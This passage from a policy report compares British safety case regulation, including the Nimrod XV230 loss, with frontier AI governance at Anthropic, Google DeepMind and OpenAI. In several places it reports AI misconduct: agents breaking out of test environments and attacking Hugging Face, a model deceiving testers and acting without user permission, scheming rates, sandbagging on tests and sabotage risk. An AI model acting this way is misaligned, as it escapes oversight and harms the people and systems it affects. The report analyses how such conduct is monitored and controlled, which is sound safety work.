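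The accord might still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI developers. A company that advertised its compliance and then dismissed its auditor could give the FTC a case, but the case would be weak because the FTC would have to show deception rather than danger.

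### Is any AI law a permissioning regime?

| Regime | Prior permission | Power to stop | Inspection | Maximum penalty | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear | Site licence, then consents at each stage | Direction or prohibition notice | Entry at any reasonable time | Unlimited fine, two years in prison | Company must justify each stage, and prove in court that no more was practicable |
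| British offshore | Accepted safety case | Prohibition notice | Same | Same | Same, through the safety case |
| British main-line rail | Safety certificate or authorisation | Prohibition notice | Same | Same | Company must show an adequate management system, and prove in court that no more was practicable |
| AISI | None | None | Only with the company's agreement | None | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | None, but notification within two weeks | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Documents and access to the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission must establish a breach or a serious concern |
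| California SB 53 | None | None | None, but the company must report | $1 million per violation | State must prove a violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | None, but registration | None | None, but the company must report | $1 million, then $3 million | State must prove a violation |
| White House accord | None | None | External auditor | None | Nobody |

None of the Western laws in the table requires a frontier developer to wait for a regulator's consent. The EU comes closest because it can remove a model from sale, but it acts after release, and the developer does not have to convince anyone beforehand.

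China does require something like permission. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, officials test the service and can withhold registration. The tests focus mainly on illegal and politically sensitive output, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. China's example shows that a state can hold back AI products until it has examined them, but it provides no evidence that officials can judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could itself escape control.

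### The case for safety cases without powers

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a government could require developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator formal power to penalise them or restrict deployment. They describe this as an extension of the reporting rules in a 2023 White House order. The requirement would keep officials informed about the best current safety practice, which they could use to write rules for less advanced models. Officials could also practise reviewing safety cases before anything depended on the result, and the government could add enforcement powers if evidence of serious risk appeared.

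This is a sensible approach, because a regulator that had to accept or refuse frontier AI safety cases tomorrow would have no settled method for deciding. HSE also had to learn from its first offshore cases, but it could draw on decades of engineering knowledge.

The design notification that an offshore operator sends HSE works much like the proposal, because HSE can comment on the design but cannot reject it. The operator takes the comments seriously because the platform will later need an accepted safety case, and by then it would be expensive to fix a fault that HSE had pointed out years earlier. If a regulator had no later decision to make, an AI developer could ignore its comments.

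Even an information-only law would need the power to penalise developers that filed nothing or filed a misleading account, or only the most careful companies would take part. It would also have to settle whether other people could use a safety case in court. Buhl and colleagues mention that a regulator could use safety cases after the event to judge whether a developer had been negligent. If safety cases could be used this way, lawyers would write them to admit as little as possible, and officials would learn less. If the law kept them out of court, companies could be franker, but they would lose one of the few reasons to act on what they wrote.

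The reporting rules that the proposal extends rested on a presidential order, which the next president revoked in January 2025. A scheme for gradually building up a regulator's expertise needs a statute behind it.

### Did the powers do the work?

One reason to doubt the information-only option is that a rig owner left the British market because its safety case could not pass. If the regime had not required acceptance, the owner could have filed its safety case and kept working. Other operators promised improvements while HSE was still deciding whether to accept their safety cases. Nobody has the power to refuse an AI developer's safety case, so Anthropic was free to drop its pledge to pause.

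In ordinary workplaces, the 1974 Act gave inspectors their powers without requiring safety cases. Elliott and Appleby report that deaths at work fell from more than 650 a year to fewer than 200, and give the Act much of the credit. If they are right, duties and inspectors can improve safety a great deal without safety cases. But they accept that other trends may have contributed. Many of the most dangerous jobs, such as coal mining, disappeared over the same period, and deaths had been falling long before 1974.

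The armed forces come closest to a test of safety cases without outside enforcement. The Ministry of Defence has to obey the general duties of the 1974 Act, but the sections on notices and prosecutions do not bind the Crown. HSE can instead serve special Crown notices or issue a formal censure, but neither has legal force or carries a penalty. Some defence activities are also exempt from other safety laws. The ministry's policy is to fill this gap with arrangements at least as good as the law requires, so far as is practicable, according to the foreword to a report on a naval reactor test site in Scotland (DNSR, 2026). DNSR, the ministry's own nuclear safety regulator, publishes its inspection findings, so workers and neighbours can see them.

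Safety cases therefore became routine in a ministry that nobody could prosecute. The ministry still had a strong reason to want honest ones, because its own people use the equipment and it can refuse to buy it. An AI developer sells to the public and bears only part of the harm, so it would have less reason to look for faults. The RAF still lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006 that had a safety case. Outside enforcement might not have found the fault, since the leak at THORP, a fully licensed nuclear plant, went unnoticed for months.

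The evidence from voluntary practice offshore is also inconclusive. Drilling contractors use their trade association's guidelines to write safety cases for rigs in countries that do not require them. Their clients often expect the document, and a rig that already has one can move more easily to a country that requires it. Companies will therefore produce safety cases without a legal order when there is a commercial reward. But nobody seems to have compared the performance of these rigs with that of similar rigs under a regulator.

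The best clue may be HSE's account of the offshore regime, in which companies prepared for a power of refusal before it took effect. A government that could not yet judge AI safety cases could encourage similar preparation by first requiring developers to file them and setting in law the date from which they would need acceptance. It could postpone the date if reviewers were not ready, but developers would have to plan for the original one.

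## Do safety cases work as a method, and why have some failed?

A safety case is worth writing only if writing it leads people to find and remove dangers. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. The document listed the fire hazard that probably destroyed one of the aircraft in 2006, but nobody dealt with it. Researchers have studied safety cases in several industries, mostly by asking people for their opinions of them.

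### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

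According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's summary, fuel probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay beside one of the tanks and ignited on a hot-air duct. The danger came from three design decisions over 20 years. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

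Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, so they could establish only a probable cause. BAE Systems, which had inherited responsibility for the design, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But British and American accident investigators supported the main conclusions of the RAF's inquiry, and the faults Haddon-Cave found in the safety case would be serious whatever started the fire.

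### How an open hazard became a tolerable one

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems had begun work on the Nimrod's safety case in 2001 and carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, which ended in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much was outstanding.

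The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge. The team signed off the work without reading the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then had to judge the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave added that the company had charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

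Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But an aircraft can fly for decades with a dangerous design if a fire requires both a fuel leak and an exposed hot surface in the same place. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013), published by the Health Foundation, a British charity, makes the general point that an organisation may feel safer than it is if it looks only at outcomes, without asking whether design or luck produced them.

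He also blamed the ministry's reorganisation of its support for aircraft and its attempt to cut the cost of that work by 20% in five years, which distracted people from safety. But he concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and that the ministry would have dealt with them, so the aircraft would not have been lost.

He blamed this safety case and the way the ministry was using the method. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a broader criticism, stating that he cited "the use of safety cases" as a major contributor to the accident. His claim that a better safety case would have saved the aircraft is hard to prove, but H73 gives it some support. The engineers had listed the right hazard two years or more before the crash, but they lacked a proper assessment of it and someone determined to close it.

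### What Haddon-Cave meant by paper safety

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Project teams routinely paid outside consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft or vehicle, to write them. Long documents helped to justify the consultants' invoices. The safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old equipment as designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure but seldom asked whether the argument was right.

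These complaints about the armed forces resembled those that witnesses had made about the railways at Lord Cullen's Ladbroke Grove inquiry. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had also warned of "shelf-ware" that nobody opens again, and of "apologetic" safety cases that explain away a fault because redesign would cost too much.

Many safety cases include a diagram in goal structuring notation, which breaks a main claim down into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams yards long. Kelly, who helped develop the notation, cautioned that elaborate graphics can make authors and readers overconfident. A diagram can show that every claim has some evidence attached, but a reader still has to read the evidence to find out whether it supports the claim.

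Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" if people used them properly. He recommended that:

- the armed forces and their regulator write them, instead of contractors;
- the people who fly and maintain the equipment have a major part in the work;
- each type of aircraft have one concise document for its whole life, owned by the regulator and backed by a single register of risks;
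- the documents be short, proportionate and easy to understand;
- the ministry rename them "risk cases", because their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety.

He also wanted to replace Defence Standard 00-56's definition, which Geoffrey Irving of AISI later adopted for AI. He proposed defining a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". His version is shorter and directs attention to risks, but it omits the requirement for a structured argument supported by evidence. A careless project team might find it easier to claim "reasonable confirmation". The older definition makes it clearer what a reviewer should ask to see.

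### Why the ministry still writes "safety cases"

In a statement titled *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The defence secretary said a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, would write requirements for "platform risk cases".

The new name did not last. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* lists the instructions that the MAA had issued by 2012, with titles such as "Safety case principles". The panel marked the recommendation as completed. The ministry does not seem to have explained publicly why it kept the old term. One plausible reason is that its contractors, its own standards and other British regulators already used it.

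The ministry also made the commands that operate the aircraft responsible for managing their own safety cases. The MAA checks the first version and audits it throughout the aircraft's service. This was probably better than Haddon-Cave's proposal to give the regulator ownership, because a regulator that owned a safety case would have to criticise its own work.

The Ministry of Defence still uses the term "safety case". Its safety policy has a part called *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024), and officials issued a revised version, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), on 1 September 2026. But some of Haddon-Cave's criticisms have become teaching material. The MAA's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for aircraft, uses the Nimrod as the example in its chapter on common pitfalls, and ONR includes the review's list of shortcomings in its guide for nuclear inspectors. Haddon-Cave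 had also complained that safety cases tended to give the customer the answer it wanted. The ministry has guidance for equipment projects on what to do if a safety case concludes that the system is not safe enough.

Clymer and colleagues use "risk case" to mean an independent counter-case. Haddon-Cave used the term differently, and a government that adopted his version for AI would still receive only the developer's account.

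### Does asking for proof of safety hide the faults?

Leveson thinks the method itself encourages this kind of failure. People who set out to support a conclusion tend to look for evidence that fits it and discount the rest (confirmation bias). A team that has to show that an aircraft is safe will collect successful tests and years of uneventful flying. An equally honest team with the same records, asked to show that the aircraft is dangerous, would look for places where fuel could leak and things the fuel could touch. Leveson would therefore have engineers look for ways a system could cause an accident, early enough to change the design.

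She also argues that a regulator can fall into the same habit. In the 2014 mailing-list exchange in which Leveson discussed accident rates, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised the argument that a regulator reviewing evidence a company has arranged to support its conclusion comes to think like the company, when it should act as an adversary.

Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, stating that research has shown that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Even if he is right, the same may be true of other ways of judging safety. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked on the System Safety Mailing List why the bias did not affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator, many of whom work for the manufacturers. Another engineer, in the list's *Contextualizing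 & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that submitted the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated them. But he thought particular rules could cause bias, such as a standard that required only weak evidence before a company could rely on software's past use.

These are the impressions of experienced people, but they do not measure how many faults the assessors missed. Civil aviation has also become a less reassuring example since 2014. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional committee criticised the regulator for leaving too much of the certification to Boeing employees. The bias therefore seems to be a problem wherever a company judges evidence about its own product. It justifies distrusting an unchallenged safety case, but it is a weak reason to prefer another system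 that also relies on the company's judgement.

### Who should do the challenging?

One remedy is to make safety case writers argue against their case as they write it. The Nimrod team, for example, could have set the strongest objection beside any claim that fuel would not reach the hot duct: Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and the refuelling system might overflow. They would then have had to answer the objection with a test or change the design.

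*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends a similar process, in which safety case writers look for ways the system might be unsafe instead of assuming it is safe. It relies more on changing how teams work than on new notations or software. This is a sensible response to Haddon-Cave's and Leveson's criticisms, though writers can still choose objections that are easy to answer.

An independent reviewer is more likely to raise awkward questions about a safety case than the people who wrote it. Kelly observed that a safety case needs one person skilled at writing it and another skilled at attacking it, and that the second is often missing. The Nimrod safety case had an official independent adviser, QinetiQ, but appointing it achieved nothing because it did not read the reports. A law could require the reviewer to record which claims it tried to disprove, what evidence it inspected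 and which objections remained open. An AI developer that gave its red team only a summary of its safety case would repeat the Ministry of Defence's mistake, even if the team were otherwise independent.

Someone must also be able to act on what the reviewer finds. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists Steinzor among the critics who think safety cases depend on the regulator to make them worthwhile. When BAE Systems and the project team signed off the Nimrod's safety case, the RAF had no single independent regulator for the safety of its aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) began work on 1 April 2010 and started auditing the commands, which have to produce action plans in response. But the MAA External Audit Panel reported that the new regulator had been short of its planned number of staff since it began. The shortage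 meant it could check fewer safety cases in depth, whatever its formal authority.

### What have researchers measured?

Most research on the method records what practitioners think or describes what they do. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases*, for example, reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who found safety cases useful for explaining safety arguments to colleagues in other disciplines but complained of poor software tools and too few experienced people. Nine interviews can identify such problems but are too few to show how common they are.

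The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* (2012) covers six industries. Experts reviewed the literature and current practice to see what hospitals could learn. They thought safety cases could bring scattered evidence together and expose unwritten assumptions, but warned that the wrong people might write them, or that they might become a paper exercise with no influence on daily work. The review did not measure accidents or systematically score the quality of documents.

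Sujan, Habli, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, also compared practice in six British industries. They suggested that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to set out their risks than to prove to a regulator that they were acceptably safe. This use is close to Haddon-Cave's idea of a risk case. They called for research into how well safety cases work and what they cost.

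In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases, which include safety cases as well as arguments about security or reliability, and reviewed ways of evaluating them. Their 2017 follow-up drew on more than 50 published sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners to set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of assurance cases. This is the most useful overview of the claims, but it relies mainly on opinion and earlier publications, and the researchers did not compare accidents in projects with and without assurance cases.

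*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin, Lamé and colleagues, 2023) studied clinical teams in a British programme as they wrote safety cases for parts of their own work, drawing on 143 interviews and 13 safety cases. The teams found hazards they had overlooked. But the work took time and skills that were in short supply, and front-line staff could not fix some of the problems they uncovered. Managers also had to choose between addressing these possible harms and addressing problems that were already injuring patients. The study is direct evidence that writing a safety case can reveal hazards, at least in organisations that have not looked for them systematically before, but it does not show that fewer patients came to harm.

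Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that companies only write safety cases at the end of development, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. They want researchers to study whether safety cases are effective and worth their cost. They note that this question is also unanswered for most other safety activities, so the lack of evidence is no reason to choose another method that has no better evidence behind it.

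### Can a reviewer put a number on confidence?

Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. Suppose the main claim depends on ten smaller claims, all of which must be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If all ten doubts come from one shared source, such as a laboratory that might have made an error in every test, the chance is still 95%. The answer depends on how the doubts are related, which reviewers usually have to guess.

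*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA paper, reviewed methods for calculating confidence in arguments such as safety cases and found little evidence that they would give trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer, and seldom tested the methods in controlled experiments or against historical cases. The paper also shows that the methods can give implausible results. A regulator should be wary of an AI developer that reports 99% confidence in its safety case, because the figure may only summarise guesses.

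### How an experiment could test the method

Major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases work, but engineers find faults often enough for researchers to study. Researchers could give engineers the same design and test records, with a serious fault hidden in them, and randomly assign half to write a case that the system is safe and half to list the ways it could fail. If Leveson is right, more of the second group should find the fault.

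The experiment could be of moderate size. If 50% of one group and 70% of the other found the fault, about 93 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A third group could write safety cases and then exchange them with colleagues for criticism, to test whether independent challenge removes the disadvantage.

The same design would suit frontier AI. A regulator could plant a fault in a developer's test records, such as a test too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, and see how often reviewers noticed it. The regulator could do this before any law required safety cases, and compare the company's own reviewers with outsiders.

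Such an experiment would miss the most important failure in the Nimrod case, because BAE Systems' engineers had already listed hazard H73. A regulator would also need to sample the hazards that a company had marked as tolerable, ask who made each decision and on what evidence, and check that evidence independently.

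## How much established safety case practice has AI adopted?

AI developers have begun to write safety arguments for their models, and OpenAI has given several senior managers the power to stop a training run. But no Western developer has to convince a regulator before going ahead, and the safety arguments differ from those that engineers write in older industries. Feakins and colleagues think the difference between the arguments is serious enough to undermine appeals to those industries. Their July 2026 critique lists 13 documents from research groups, AISI and AI companies, and they note that none of the AI safety case research they cite has been formally peer reviewed.

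### Judging a finished model

Their main complaint is that AI researchers ask whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers in other industries build the safety argument from the first design to retirement. Clymer and colleagues, for example, write about a "deployment window" and focus on release decisions, though they add that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about further training. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where engineers test how parts cope with bird strikes but make aircraft safe mainly through decisions throughout development. A developer that examines only the finished model can say little more than that it found no problems.

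Starting a safety case late also limits what the developer can do. Established practice is to eliminate a hazard where possible, and otherwise to make it less likely or less harmful. Before training, a developer can keep documents about making pathogens out of the training data. After training, the developer mostly has to rely on teaching the model to refuse, filtering its answers and restricting who can use it.

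The critics also find hazard identification thin. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a slightly wrong goal acquired in training is a hazard immediately or only once someone can foresee enough deaths, and who decides. Offshore safety cases also focus on major accidents and leave ordinary injuries to other law, but an operator has to trace a major accident back to small beginnings, such as a leaking joint. A developer that ignored small faults in a model's behaviour would miss the equivalent beginnings of a catastrophe.

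### From a test result to a claim

The critics also object that the argument connecting evidence to a claim can be missing. They found that a 2025 template for showing that a model cannot help with cyber-attacks puts evidence beneath the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between.

Suppose that a model has failed all 50 hacking tasks in a test. This supports the claim only if the tasks cover the attacks that matter, the testers gave the model the tools a real attacker would have, and the model did not recognise the test and hold back. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and a reviewer can challenge them only if the developer writes them down. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic gave a similar warning in November 2026, arguing that single-prompt tests may not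 reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Feakins and colleagues give only one example of a missing argument, so they do not show how common the fault is.

Two of their other objections are weaker. They complain that hard standards would defeat the purpose of safety cases, which is difficult to reconcile with Britain's use of minimum standards alongside safety cases offshore. They also criticise Clymer and colleagues for recommending "risk cases", which the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected. But the ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's proposed replacement for the safety case, not the kind of independent counter-case that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

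### The critics' worked case

To show the alternative, Feakins and colleagues drew a safety argument in goal structuring notation. Its main goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this goal between two dangers: deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing different goals, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under each danger, separate arguments cover development, deployment and post-deployment, with evidence beneath each goal.

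Their reasoning about CBRN weapons shows how the steps fit together:

1. The model can help with weapons because its training data includes relevant material. The developer cannot remove all of it from such a large collection.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This reduces the risk, but some users will still get round the refusals.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
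4. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what remains, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users, which training on human feedback can cause.

This record is clearly better than a list of test scores, because a reviewer can see why the developer added each safeguard and who accepted the remaining risk. It would also show whether anyone had tried to remove the dangerous material before training.

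The evidence is harder to judge, and placing it in a diagram does not settle whether it is good enough. On deception, Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported cutting the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Even at a rate of 0.5%, a model would scheme 5,000 times in a million similar tasks. The true rate could be higher if the model behaved better because it knew researchers were testing it.

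The critics also point out that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to have unlimited severity. They suggest that, under ALARP, a developer could still release a model if the cost of further safeguards were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But if the harm is unlimited, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing it, so ALARP makes the problem worse. To use ALARP, a developer would first need a finite estimate of the harm or a regulator's limit on the probability.

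Feakins and colleagues present their safety case as a basic illustration and plan to develop it. It covers two of many dangers and relies on evidence from published studies, some about different models, so it does not yet describe any one system.

### How good are the replies?

The best defence of the AI researchers is that engineers design a reactor part by part, whereas developers train a model and then find out what it can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Australia's national science agency, makes this argument. It says that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and predictable components, which AI models lack. Developers often have no agreed correct answer to test a model against, so they have to compare it with an existing system that nobody has certified.

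This explains why much of the evidence comes late, but it does not justify leaving out the developer's earlier decisions, such as which data to use, which behaviour to reward and how to isolate the model during training. Lee and colleagues agree with the critics that a safety case should begin at design and change with each round of testing and monitoring. They add that a business may build on another company's model, which can change without notice. The business's safety case could then become out of date even if the business changes nothing.

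Some AI researchers do consider a model's whole life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss it briefly and that Hilton and colleagues include steps during development, though with little detail. They object to Hilton and colleagues splitting the work into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at different stages affect one another. Nuclear practice counts against this objection, since ONR's licence conditions require safety cases for every phase and ONR releases hold points one at a time. Separate documents cause trouble only if the later ones ignore the earlier ones.

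The critics' argument about organisations is stronger. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable models, but they think these arguments matter more as models become more capable. The loss of the Nimrod and the leak at THORP support their view, since in both cases people failed to act on information they already had.

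AI researchers call many of their safety case documents "sketches" or "templates", and Buhl and colleagues discuss what still has to happen before safety cases can substantially inform decisions. It would be unfair to judge this work as if it were finished, but by early 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their safety frameworks, so they were promising to use a method that its developers considered incomplete.

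### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that developers should write safety cases. He thinks having to argue that a model is safe would damage researchers' judgement. Because experts disagree so much about the risks, he would rather researchers collected evidence, including evidence of danger. He also doubts that companies could write convincing safety cases within a few years, or that they would stop development if they could not.

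Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already does what Greenblatt wants, because the people writing it collect evidence about risks throughout development. They think his criticism applies to the AI version of the method and echoes old debates among safety engineers. This answer is only partly convincing, because confirmation bias can affect how people use evidence as well as how they collect it. The Nimrod's project team knew of the fire hazard and still called it tolerable.

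The answer also does not address Greenblatt's point that if a company will release a model whatever the document concludes, an honest estimate of the danger is more useful than a weak argument for safety. Clymer, who led one of the papers that promoted AI safety cases, has since favoured risk reports for the near term, because they take less work and do not require a company to persuade everyone that its model is safe. However, a risk report does not by itself require anyone to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

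### Risk reports at Anthropic and release reviews at Google

Anthropic has moved toward safety case practice. Its February 2026 policy relies on published risk reports, written by its staff, that describe the dangers its models pose, its safeguards and the remaining risk. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its models would sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe. METR reviewed the reasoning at Anthropic's invitation and agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the analysis.

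Anthropic publishes the reports with some passages removed, so outsiders can examine much of the argument. But no report is known to have stopped a model. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to safety incidents. The article does not link the delay to a risk report.

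Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, uses the term "safety case". When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, staff must argue that the safeguards are adequate, and an internal body reviews the argument before release. The revision extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Google publishes summaries of its tests, but not the full safety cases. It is not known to have held back a model because its safety case failed.

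### OpenAI's rules for training

OpenAI's rules come closer to a nuclear hold point because they apply while a model is still in training. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken out of test environments and attacked Hugging Face. It proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

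*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The leader of a run is responsible for a document on how OpenAI trains, contains and monitors the model. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the document, and any one of them can veto the run. The board's safety committee and auditors can also see the document.

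During training, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If someone finds a new fault that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

Several of these measures address failures in older industries. An automatic pause does not depend on someone choosing to respond, whereas staff at THORP ignored alarms for months. The dissent report makes one person responsible for attacking the argument, a role Kelly found was often missing. The vetoes go beyond OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, under which an internal safety group made recommendations that the company's leaders could reject.

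In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz considered the measures far better than existing practice but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that OpenAI was relying on a list of risks that might be incomplete. He wanted more people to have vetoes, including the board and technical staff. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. Offshore operators similarly report gas leaks that never catch fire.

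The September rules also left out use inside the company and public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covered released models but only some internal uses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, partly closed this gap. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI wrote that its safety group "may" review these decisions, so the group's review does not appear to be automatic.

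### Have OpenAI's safety cases stopped anything?

OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases, but it is not known to have published one. It has promised to publish its findings after investigating serious incidents. That would help outsiders learn from failures, but it would not let them check the safety argument for a training run before something went wrong.

OpenAI paused training in August, before it published the guidelines. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and news of the cancellation came out on the day it published the guidelines. According to thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and had sometimes gone ahead without a user's permission. The cancellation shows that test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but not that a written safety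 case stopped this one.

The vetoes and dissent reports also depend on employees feeling free to disagree with their managers. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, an employee writing a dissent report has less protection than an offshore safety representative, whom the law has protected from unfair dismissal since 1992.

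To complement its safety cases, OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access in November. But it can ask them to remove confidential information from what they publish, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Comparison with offshore and nuclear practice

| Item | British offshore and nuclear practice | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who requires the argument | The law | The company's own policy |
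| Who writes it | The operator | The developer |
| Period covered | Design to dismantling | Anthropic reports on existing models; Google reviews releases and some internal uses; OpenAI reviews training and each later stage |
| Hazards | Every hazard that could cause a major accident | Severe risks that the company selects |
| Test of safety | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Thresholds and judgements that the company sets |
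| Internal challenge | Nuclear safety committee; independent checks of offshore safety equipment | OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes; Google's internal review |
| Outside review | HSE or ONR, which can refuse permission | Invited organisations, which cannot refuse permission |
| Publication | Offshore safety cases generally stay private; ONR publishes some assessments | Anthropic publishes edited reports, Google publishes test summaries, and OpenAI has published no known safety case |
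| Work stopped | A rig left British waters; ONR withheld a licence for Sizewell C until 2024 | OpenAI cancelled a release after tests, with no known role for a written safety case |

AI companies have come closest to established practice in challenging safety cases internally, which they can do without new law. Anthropic publishes more than offshore operators usually do. But offshore operators can keep their safety cases private partly because HSE reads them and can reject them. If an AI developer keeps its safety case private, nobody outside the company can judge it except organisations the developer invites.

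OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a hold point for the whole industry. InfoCom reported on 1 December that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wanted developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed each agreed level of capability. The test for the first level would focus on whether people could monitor the model.

The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without reaching the next hold point. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code, whereas ONR can see whether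 a company has begun to install a reactor vessel.

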